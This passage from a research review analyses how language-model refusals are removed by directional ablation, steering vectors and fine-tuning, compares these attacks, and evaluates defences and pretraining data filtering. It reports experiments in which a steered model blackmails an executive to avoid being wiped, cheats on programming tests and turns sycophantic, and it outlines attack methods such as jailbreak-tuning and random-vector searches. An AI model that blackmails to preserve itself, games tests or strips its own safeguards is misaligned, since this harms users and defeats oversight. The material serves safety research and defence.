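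In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive who could prevent this is having an affair. No one asks it to blackmail anyone. When the researchers steered the model towards "desperate", it blackmailed the executive in 72 per cent of trials. When they steered it away from "calm", it did so in 66 per cent, and when they steered it towards "calm" or away from "desperate", it never did. The unsteered model sometimes blackmailed the executive too, so steering made an existing behaviour more or less common.

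Another test used seven programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered most strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when steered most strongly towards it. On one task the unsteered model cheated 30 per cent of the time, and moderate steering could raise this to 100 per cent or lower it to 0. The model's written reasoning showed no obvious emotion when it was steered towards "desperate", so a reader would have had little warning.

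Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced it, but this was because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic. In one test, the user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely disagreed, but the steered one encouraged the belief.

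Unlike Cao and colleagues' vectors, these fully meet the condition "without retraining". The researchers who produced these vectors had complete access to a closed model. No comparable result shows that deleting the refusal direction makes a model blackmail people or cheat.

Premise 3 therefore needs to be split. Removing the refusal direction can leave a capable model that fulfils harmful requests, and such a model is unaligned in that narrow sense. The model can usually still tell what is harmful, though Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception. Harmful behaviour that nobody requested has come from other vectors, and it can't be inferred from a count of missing refusals.

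### Does steering reveal a model's values?

One might object that none of the steering results bear on alignment, because the experimenter imposes the behaviour from outside. If someone adds a vector for desperation and the model then acts desperately, the vector caused the behaviour. On this view, blackmail by a steered Claude is not evidence about Claude's values.

The objection is right that behaviour under steering doesn't show what a model would do without it, so the 72 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people. Strong enough steering can also produce activations that no text would produce, and the resulting behaviour may have little to do with how the model normally operates.

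But steering can also act on something the model already uses. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, without any steering, activation along the "desperate" vector rose as the model repeatedly failed a programming test and fell after it found a way to cheat. In a separate experiment, the vectors most active on a model's preferred activities also most increased its preference for an activity when added (a correlation of 0.85 over 35 vectors). Steering with these vectors is more informative than steering with an arbitrary one because it increases a quantity that already varies with the situation and affects the model's choices.

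Sofroniew and colleagues also consider the reply that the model is only simulating a character. They answer that the model performs all its tasks by producing the words and actions of a character, the assistant, so whatever it uses to represent characters affects what it does. This seems correct about behaviour, but it leaves open whether the model has values in any deeper sense. The researchers state that they make no claim that the model feels anything.

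Removing a direction should be interpreted differently from adding one. If a model gives harmful help after ablation, the edit has removed one thing that kept the model from applying its ordinary tendency to follow instructions to harmful requests, rather than adding a wish to do harm. The result shows how much of the model's safety depended on that one thing, whatever the model's values are.

### What matters for security

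A convincing phishing email does the same harm whether or not the model that wrote it could explain why phishing is wrong. The model's remaining ability to recognise harm helps only if something acts on it, such as a monitor that blocks the reply. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness signal. In their tests on Qwen2, it caught 75 per cent of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But an attacker running the model at home would not install the detector.

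Vectors for desperation or dishonesty would not help a criminal who only wants a phishing email. They mainly threaten people who rely on a model that somebody else is steering, such as the customers of a compromised hosting company.

How long the change lasts also matters. An edit to the weights is permanent, while steering ends when the program stops adding the vector. Even then, harmful text already in the conversation can still influence later replies.

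Neither ablation nor steering teaches the model facts. Ablation only removes a component of the activations. A steering vector for Qwen3.5 27B has 5,120 numbers at each layer and is the same for every prompt, so it cannot hold the answers to thousands of different questions. The content of a harmful answer must come from the weights, the prompt or the model's tools. An edited model that never learned how to make a particular toxin will comply with a request for instructions but get the chemistry wrong.

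The edit can still reveal abilities that refusals had hidden. A developer who tests only the unedited model for dangerous knowledge may record a refusal where an attacker with the weights would get a correct answer.

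## How it compares with fine-tuning attacks

Someone who has a model's weights can also stop it from refusing by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. According to premise 4, activation arithmetic is the better choice because it is cheaper and avoids controls designed for fine-tuning.

### Training the refusals away

A fine-tuning attack works like safety training with the examples reversed. The attacker pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. At each step the program computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted text. If the model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. When training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7, and the model begins about half its replies that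 way.

Fine-tuning attacks date from 2023. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites several early papers in which training on a few harmful examples was enough to remove a model's safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Llama 2 70B, and Zhan and colleagues did it to GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken refusals, so a developer could weaken them by accident.

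Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so attackers often use LoRA. It keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 64,000, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Weight orthogonalisation fits the same formula. It changes W by −r̂(r̂ᵀW), so B is the single column −r̂ and A is the single row r̂ᵀW. A LoRA attack on the same matrices could therefore produce exactly this edit, but it would not necessarily do so, because gradient descent favours any change that makes the attacker's example answers more likely. This may include changes to the model's style and competence.

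Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, saw such side effects from fine-tuning when they tried both attacks on Meta's Llama 3 models. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately removed a refusal direction from the weights. A judge model then rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The models with the refusal direction removed answered about as well as before.

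### Access, data and cost

| | Directional ablation | Fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, or a service that can measure and remove a direction | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Data | Harmful and harmless requests | Requests with answers, though harmless text can have some effect |
| Computing | Forward runs, then one calculation | Gradient steps over the examples |
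| Persistence | While the program applies it, or permanent if written into the weights | Permanent in the trained copy |
| Reversal without the original weights | Impossible once written into the weights | Easy if the LoRA matrices are still separate |
| New knowledge | None | Possible, but slow |

An attacker can use either method on open-weight models. On closed models, ordinary customers cannot read or change activations, but some providers sell them fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service had moderation systems to stop harmful fine-tuning, while Google's Vertex AI had none. Hossain and colleagues note that even where a provider checks the data, an attacker can mix a little harmful data into a harmless set or tie the bad behaviour to a hidden trigger.

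This weakens premise 4. Checks on training data protect closed models, but most attackers cannot use activation arithmetic on those models. Attackers who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own hardware face no such checks, because no provider sees their training data. With open-weight models, activation arithmetic would help an attacker avoid a control on fine-tuning only if that control were built into the weights.

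Ablation has a small advantage over fine-tuning in the data it requires, because the attacker doesn't have to write or find harmful answers. But Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 such answers for fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues took 1,350 from an existing collection. Fine-tuning can also do some damage without any harmful answers. After Hossain and colleagues trained models on passages from ordinary books, Llama 3 8B had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 across the malicious attacks.

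Ablation also takes less computing than fine-tuning because it involves no training, as Dombrowski and colleagues confirm, though they describe both attacks as needing relatively little. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of ablating a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5, but someone who can afford to run such a model can usually afford to train it on a few dozen examples. Dombrowski and colleagues were able to fine-tune a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B on their eight processors but not to ablate it, so their results for this model, their largest, come from fine-tuning alone.

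The attacks also differ in how someone could undo them. If an attacker used LoRA and kept the added matrices in a separate file, removing that file restores the model. Ablation can't be reversed from the edited model alone, because it destroys information. In the toy model, it turns both (2, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 6) into (0.32, 1, −0.24), so nobody can tell from the result which vector it started from. The original columns of an edited weight matrix are lost in the same way. This matters little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the original again.

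### Releasing knowledge and adding it

For most attackers, the two methods achieve the same thing. Kuo and colleagues point out that pretrained models already hold a lot of harmful knowledge, so fine-tuning attacks often serve to remove refusals rather than teach the model anything.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, answered about 85 per cent. Removing the safeguards by either method barely changed these scores, but it raised the rate at which the models complied with openly dangerous requests from under 5 per cent for most of the original models to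 as much as 95 per cent.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its accuracy by its rate of compliance. A model with an accuracy of 0.85 scores 0.04 if it complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95 per cent. A less knowledgeable model, with an accuracy of 0.55, scores only 0.52 at 95 per cent compliance. Removing safeguards therefore adds more danger in larger models, even if they refuse as reliably as smaller ones beforehand. The estimate assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test, so it may overstate the danger.

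Removing a model's refusals can make an existing ability look like a new one. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports on "abliterated" code-writing models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On one set of tasks, the edited 14-billion-parameter model wrote code with valid syntax in 95 per cent of cases. The original scored 0 because it refused every request, so the paper treats the change as one in compliance.

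Fine-tuning can go further, because models acquire knowledge by training on new text. An attacker could continue the training with technical papers that the developer had left out. This takes far more data and time than removing refusals. In the largest such attempt covered below, 17 hours of training on 305 million tokens of biology text did not restore what the developers had left out.

### Which attack is stronger?

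The two most detailed recent studies seem to have opposite findings. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Six of the attacks trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless text, and one changed its internal representations while it ran. For each of the eight training attacks, they tried 40 configurations per model and kept the most harmful one that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 per cent.

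One full fine-tuning run on Qwen3 8B, chosen without this limit, cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent. Even with the limit, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack.

The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful requests in the training data and later uses the same prompt when asking the model for help. Its mean score was 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers scored 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The other three attacks with harmful data, one of which used French translations, scored between 0.76 and 0.79. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack on internal representations had a comparatively mild effect.

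We can learn little about activation arithmetic from that last result. The attack uses gradient descent to find a few vectors that take the place of tokens in the prompt. It does not compute a refusal direction or remove anything from the activations. It also takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues ran it with one fixed configuration instead of 40. Directional ablation is not among the nine attacks they report.

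Kuo and colleagues found that ablation succeeded more often than fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B without any added defence, a form of weight orthogonalisation had an attack success rate of 99.0 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for fine-tuning.

However, their fine-tuning attack was weak. They trained on 1,000 examples, of which only 100 were harmful, following a recipe from an earlier paper on defences. Diluting the data this way suits an attacker who has to get past a provider's checks, but someone with the weights has no reason to do it. When Hossain and colleagues tested a similarly restricted LoRA attack on Llama 3 8B, with 2 per cent harmful data and a cap on training length, it scored 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the full attack.

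The ablation attack, by contrast, had many tries at each request. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at several strengths, producing 96 versions of the model, and counted a request as fulfilled if any version fulfilled it. For the defended models, they also report the success rate when the attacker chooses a single version in advance, using other requests. With a defence called SEAM, the success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, falls from 73 to 58 per cent. With another defence, TAR, it falls from 26 to 6 per cent, about the same as with no attack. They give no single-version figure for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much of the 99.0 per cent depends on having many tries.

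The two studies also use different scales. Kuo and colleagues report the share of replies that a judge model labels harmful, while Hossain and colleagues average a graded score, StrongREJECT. A model that answers every harmful request, and gets 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness each time, has a StrongREJECT score of 0.75, but a yes-or-no judge might give it 100 per cent.

Finally, Kuo and colleagues set no limit on how much capability an attacked model could lose. This probably makes little difference for ablation, since a single edit lowered the undefended model's MMLU score only from 68.0 to 67.0 per cent. They report no MMLU score for the fine-tuned model.

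The studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different activation attacks and very different fine-tuning attacks. Neither compares ablation with a well-tuned fine-tuning attack under the same judge and limit on damage. On the Llama models of 2024, ablation and fine-tuning can both remove most refusals, and the gap between them is probably smaller than in Kuo and colleagues' figures.

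### Defences against fine-tuning

Any defence for an open-weight model has to be in the weights before release. TAR and SEAM, two such defences, try to make safety training survive a fine-tuning attack.

TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during defensive training. At each training step, it runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the current weights and measures how much more likely the attacked copy is to refuse than to give a harmful answer. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would be more likely to refuse. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

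SEAM tries to make fine-tuning on harmful answers also damage the model's ordinary abilities. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for harmless ones. Suppose a model has two weights, the harmful gradient is (1, 2) and the harmless one is (−1, −2). An attacker's training step might change the weights by −0.1 × (1, 2), or (−0.1, −0.2). The loss on harmless text then rises by about (−0.1) × (−1) + (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.5, which means the model has become worse at ordinary tasks.

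Ablation doesn't trigger SEAM's defence because it takes no gradient steps. TAR doesn't train against ablation either, since it simulates only fine-tuning attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against ablation, along with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), their own defence against it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
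|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

SEAM made almost no difference to either attack. TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning by about a third but cut that of ablation by only a sixth. Three other defences against fine-tuning left fine-tuning's success rate between 56.8 and 75.8 per cent, and Kuo and colleagues consider the models with these defences vulnerable to ablation too.

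### Two figures for the same defence

In Kuo and colleagues' main comparison, ablation succeeds on only 26 per cent of BeaverTails requests against TAR, compared with 83 per cent elsewhere in the same paper. They don't comment on the difference, although the model and the attack are nominally the same.

The measurements are known to differ in their judge model and their set of requests. The main comparison uses HarmBench's judge, while the table above uses BeaverDam, a judge from the makers of BeaverTails, on a held-out part of BeaverTails. The undefended model also scores higher in the table (99 per cent instead of 85), as does SEAM (98 instead of 73), so BeaverDam or its set of requests is evidently more favourable to the attacker.

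That cannot easily account for the whole gap, because TAR gains 57 points while SEAM gains 25. TAR damages the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0 per cent in the undefended version to 47.4. If the attacked model often produces vague or broken text on a harmful subject, the two judges might disagree about whether it counts as harm. The researchers may also have trained the TAR models differently for the two comparisons. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

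At least one other discrepancy is unrelated to the choice of judge. On HarmBench requests, one table gives 33 per cent for ablation against TAR and another gives 77, although both are supposed to report the same search over all 96 edits. Until someone repeats the experiment, we can't tell whether TAR resists ablation strongly or only slightly. The results for SEAM are safer to rely on, because ablation succeeds on most requests in both comparisons.

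### Defences against changes to activations

ART adapts TAR's method to ablation. During training, it computes a refusal direction at every layer and ablates the one that makes harmful answers most likely when removed. It then adjusts the original weights to make the ablated model worse at producing those answers, while a second loss term trains the intact model to refuse.

This cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B from 99.0 to 65.0 per cent, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time. Combining ART with TAR gave the best results overall, though ablation still succeeded on two-thirds of the requests. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 93 to 49 per cent, but the defended model wrongly refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. Others have since proposed similar defences, including *INSEP* (2026), which is designed to make the refusal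 direction inseparable.

An earlier defence, ReFAT, also simulates the ablation of refusal during safety training. Hossain and colleagues included a version of Llama 3 8B with this training among their 21 models. After the malicious attacks, it refused about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused 10 per cent of harmful requests, so ReFAT, like ART, gave no visible protection against fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues did not test ReFAT against ablation, the attack it was built to resist.

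Latent adversarial training is more general. While the model trains, an optimiser searches for changes to its activations that would make it misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite them. Ablation also changes the activations, so this training might help against it, at least if the optimiser's changes are as large as the ones ablation makes. After a fine-tuning attack, the model with latent adversarial training refused about as rarely as the undefended one, as did the model trained with ReFAT.

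Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On one model, TAR slightly lowered the average score after malicious attacks, from 0.85 to 0.79. The results were better when they tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack. One of these, Booster, lowered the score for Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same tuning achieved very little.

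New defences tend to look good when they first appear, possibly because outsiders have not yet tested them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences hold for only several hundred. Outsiders have tested defences against fine-tuning for years, but defences against ablation are newer and few people have tried to break them.

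Premise 4 is therefore right that ablation gets past some defences against fine-tuning, most clearly SEAM. But fine-tuning also gets past some defences against ablation, as the results for ART and ReFAT show, and an attacker with the weights can try both. Ablation's advantage is that it takes little effort to try first. It rarely gives such an attacker anything that a competent fine-tuning attack could not.

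### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If an attacker can always remove a model's refusals, its developer can instead try to limit the harmful information it can provide. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from the pretraining data would keep that knowledge out of a model.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One filter removed every document that contained at least two entries from a list of terms related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology.

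The researchers' fine-tuning attack ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered-out subject. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to what they were before. This defence quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same articles.

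O'Brien and colleagues did not test directional ablation. They had not trained their models as chatbots, so there was little refusal to remove. Their result should still apply to it, because deleting a component of the activations cannot supply facts that the weights do not hold. They also tried adding optimised vectors to the activations, which raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions by a surprising amount. The same attack failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the vectors led the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Such tricks can raise scores on this test, where always choosing the longest answer is right 46 per cent of the time.

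Filtering doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing information. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. But fine-tuning combined with such a passage defeated every defence the researchers tried. An attacker who already has the right passage may need the model less, though a model that can search the web might find the passage for them.

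The researchers also trained the models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make it harder to teach them the real information later. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

A model that lacks harmful knowledge can still learn it quickly, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Two models can behave identically but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u and v. With u = 0, the output is 0 whether v is 1 or 100. But the gradient for u is proportional to v, and so is the effect of a change in u on the output, so the first training step moves the output 10,000 times as far when v is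 100 as when v is 1. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that holds no harmful information by their measures and still recovers the harmful ability in one step. The proof does not show that ordinary filtered models relearn this fast, but it does mean that developers have to test how fast their models relearn.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Facts about particular pathogens appear in a limited set of documents, but writing a phishing email takes little more than fluent English and some knowledge of how people behave, which no developer could filter out. In Agnihotri and colleagues' experiments, the model with only filtered and rewritten pretraining data lost many of its refusals after the edit, so filtering does not protect refusal itself.

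Computer hacking falls in between, because it draws on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing the weights of a model better at hacking than any existing one.

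The filtering had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released model and 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The rest of the training thus added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Removing a refusal direction from the released model could not restore the lost 9.5 points, but it could make the model use its remaining ability on requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning on hacking material might recover some of the lost ability, but it would require training one of the largest open models in existence.

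## When the steering vector was meant for something else

A company that steers its chatbot towards answering in Portuguese may accidentally weaken its refusals, without anyone looking for a refusal direction. A customer who can only send the chatbot messages may then take advantage. The problem is worse for a service that lets customers steer the model themselves, because a vector for tone or format can weaken refusals even if the provider blocks every vector aimed at refusal.

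### How a vector for one thing moves another

A steering vector for tone or format usually has some component along the refusal direction because concepts share dimensions, so adding it to a model's activations also shifts them along that direction.

Suppose each activation in a toy model has two numbers. The first measures refusal and the second measures how Portuguese the reply will be. Later layers refuse whenever the first number is above 3. A harmful request produces (4, 1), so the model refuses it. Someone computes a vector for Portuguese and gets (−0.6, 3), which points almost entirely along the second number. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about −0.2.

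Adding the vector once gives (3.4, 4), and the model refuses in Portuguese. Adding it twice gives (2.8, 7), and the model answers. If the vector had been (0.6, 3), adding it twice would have moved a harmless request from (2, 1) to (3.2, 7), and the model would have wrongly refused it.

A simple fix in this example is to remove the vector's component along the refusal direction before using it. That leaves (0, 3). Adding this twice to the harmful request gives (4, 7), which is as Portuguese as before but still above the refusal threshold.

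### Vectors for character traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models for this effect: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for nine traits other than refusal, including sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct.

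The steered models received 100 harmful requests, first as plain text and then with one of two simple jailbreak prompts. One told the model to begin with a sentence agreeing to the request, and the other banned apologies and other typical words of refusal. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreak prompts, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. The vectors that weakened safety therefore did so mainly by making simple jailbreaks more effective. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average change was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 points with the agreeing sentence.

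The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy made attacks more successful, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in how strongly the vectors changed the success of the agreeing-sentence attack. Qwen2.5 3B showed no such relationship for this attack, though it did for the other jailbreak prompt and for plain requests. Each of these figures is based on only nine vectors. Among the Qwen models with a clear relationship, the larger ones were more sensitive to overlap. By the fitted line for the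 32-billion-parameter model, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the refusal direction raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a vector at right angles to it.

The repair from the toy example worked less well than this would lead us to expect. When Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models. For Qwen2.5 14B with the agreeing sentence, the effect fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

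A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction can predict the damage to refusal without causing most of it. Refusal might, for example, depend equally on two numbers in the activation, of which researchers have measured only the first. If every vector that lowers the first also lowers the second by the same amount, overlap with the first predicts the damage perfectly, but removing that overlap prevents only half of it. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since Wollschläger and colleagues had found several independent directions that control refusal. Li and colleagues also note that later layers could put the removed component back.

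*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) had more success by searching each vector for the harmful component instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. The researchers used an optimiser to look for a component that weakened safety but contributed little to the intended behaviour. They then averaged the components from three behaviours and removed that average from a vector for a fourth, sycophancy. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the vector's increase in attack success rate from 10.6 points to 4.7 and left the sycophancy intact. Different vectors therefore seem to damage safety partly in the same way.

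### Vectors that make a model more useful

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want, whereas few companies would make a chatbot sycophantic on purpose. One vector makes a model more willing to answer, and the other makes it write in JSON, a format that other programs can read. In the paper's scenario, the developer steers the model for all customers, and the attacker has no access to the steering.

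Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised the share of replies that were valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent. But both also raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak prompt. The compliance vector raised it from 2 to 38.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0 to 11.5 per cent in Llama 2 7B.

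Xiong and colleagues computed the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant openings, using only harmless requests. The vector is still close to a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so its effect is not very surprising. A developer who adds it is more or less carrying out the attack that Arditi and colleagues described. The JSON vector is better evidence that steering can make a model less safe by accident, because it concerns only the format of the reply. Adding it led Llama 2 7B to fulfil 46 harmful requests, when it had fulfilled none before.

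Format may matter because a refusal usually begins with a few stock words. A reply that opens with a curly bracket has already passed the point where "I'm sorry" would normally come, and the model then continues the reply it has begun. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of a reply, which supports this explanation. They also found that both vectors moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot, 58 per cent of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering, but the plotting method distorts distances, so the exact share means little.

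Steering also helped attackers who were already using a jailbreak. One automated attack, which rewrites a request until the model complies, succeeded on 77 per cent of requests against Llama 2 7B without steering, 89 per cent with the JSON vector and 95 per cent with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but these results come from only 50 requests. For one of them, the JSON vector raised the success rate from 10 to 14 per cent, a difference of two requests.

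The developer in this scenario would see better scores on every test of usefulness and would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it reran its safety tests on the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend rerunning them after any change to the vector, its strength or where it is applied. In a preliminary experiment, including harmful requests in the data for the compliance vector reduced the damage.

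### Random vectors and harmless features

The overlap explanation predicts that steering with a vector at right angles to the refusal direction is safe. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this from models steered with random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector as long as the activation would therefore typically change the activation's component along the refusal direction by less than 2 per cent of the activation's length.

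They tried 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 harmful requests, none of which the unsteered models had fulfilled. Across all combinations of vector and request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8 per cent. The results depended heavily on the subject. For Llama, the rate was 13 per cent for fraud and deception but 0.1 per cent for sexual content. General damage to the model does not explain the harmful answers, since Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1 per cent at the strength they used and the judge model counted incoherent replies as safe. People who checked 100 replies that the judge had labelled harmful agreed with 94 of the labels.

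They also tested the directions of individual features from the sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.1 8B. Of 1,000 features, 817 led the model to fulfil at least one of the 100 harmful requests, and 353 led it to fulfil at least five. The most damaging feature, which led it to fulfil 35, represented modal verbs such as "might". On the full set of requests, the features did about as much damage as random vectors, even though they had meaningful labels.

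The harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering can disrupt how refusal forms, as well as push against it once it has formed. This is plausible because later layers do not respond proportionally to a push, but the researchers did not trace the mechanism. Their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that trait vectors did overlap with refusal. Overlap makes harm more predictable, but vectors without it can still occasionally cause harm.

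It is hard for a provider to clear a feature for general use, because a feature that made the model comply with a harmful request in one category was not much more likely to do so in another. A feature can therefore pass a short safety test and still fail on the next request. *SteeringSafety*, an evaluation framework, also found on three models that the damage depended on the combination of model, steering method and aspect of safety, so results for one combination are weak evidence about another.

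Korznikov and colleagues also showed the problem on Goodfire's interface, which was open to the public. When they amplified a feature for brand identity at the default settings, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a disclaimer that it was not really going to write a scam email, then wrote one. In other cases it presented its harmful answer as fiction. Goodfire's policy was to withhold features associated with dangerous content, but a reviewer would have had little reason to withhold one for brand identity.

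### Steering without seeing the activations

The random-vector result means an attacker has less need for read access. Someone who can add vectors but sees only the model's replies can try many vectors and keep those that work.

An attacker's chance of success with this method depends on the request. If tries were independent, someone who tried 50 random vectors on a request with a 13 per cent chance of success per vector would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.87⁵⁰ is above 0.99). With a 0.1 per cent chance per vector, 50 tries would produce a harmful answer only about 5 per cent of the time.

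The attacker can also combine the vectors that work. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model fulfil the same harmful request, then tested the averaged vector on 99 other requests. Its success rate was 63.4 per cent on Falcon 3 7B, compared with 5.7 per cent for single random vectors, and 50.4 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B, about twice the rate for single vectors. On Qwen2.5 32B, however, the averaged vector did worse than single vectors.

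Averaging probably helps here, as it does in computing a refusal direction, because it mostly cancels the parts that the vectors don't share. Suppose each successful vector has length 1 and a small component, 0.05, along some direction that weakens refusal. The average of 20 such vectors still has a component of 0.05 in that direction, but the unrelated parts average out to a length of about 0.22. Scaling the average back up to length 1 raises the component that weakens refusal to about 0.22, more than four times its original size.

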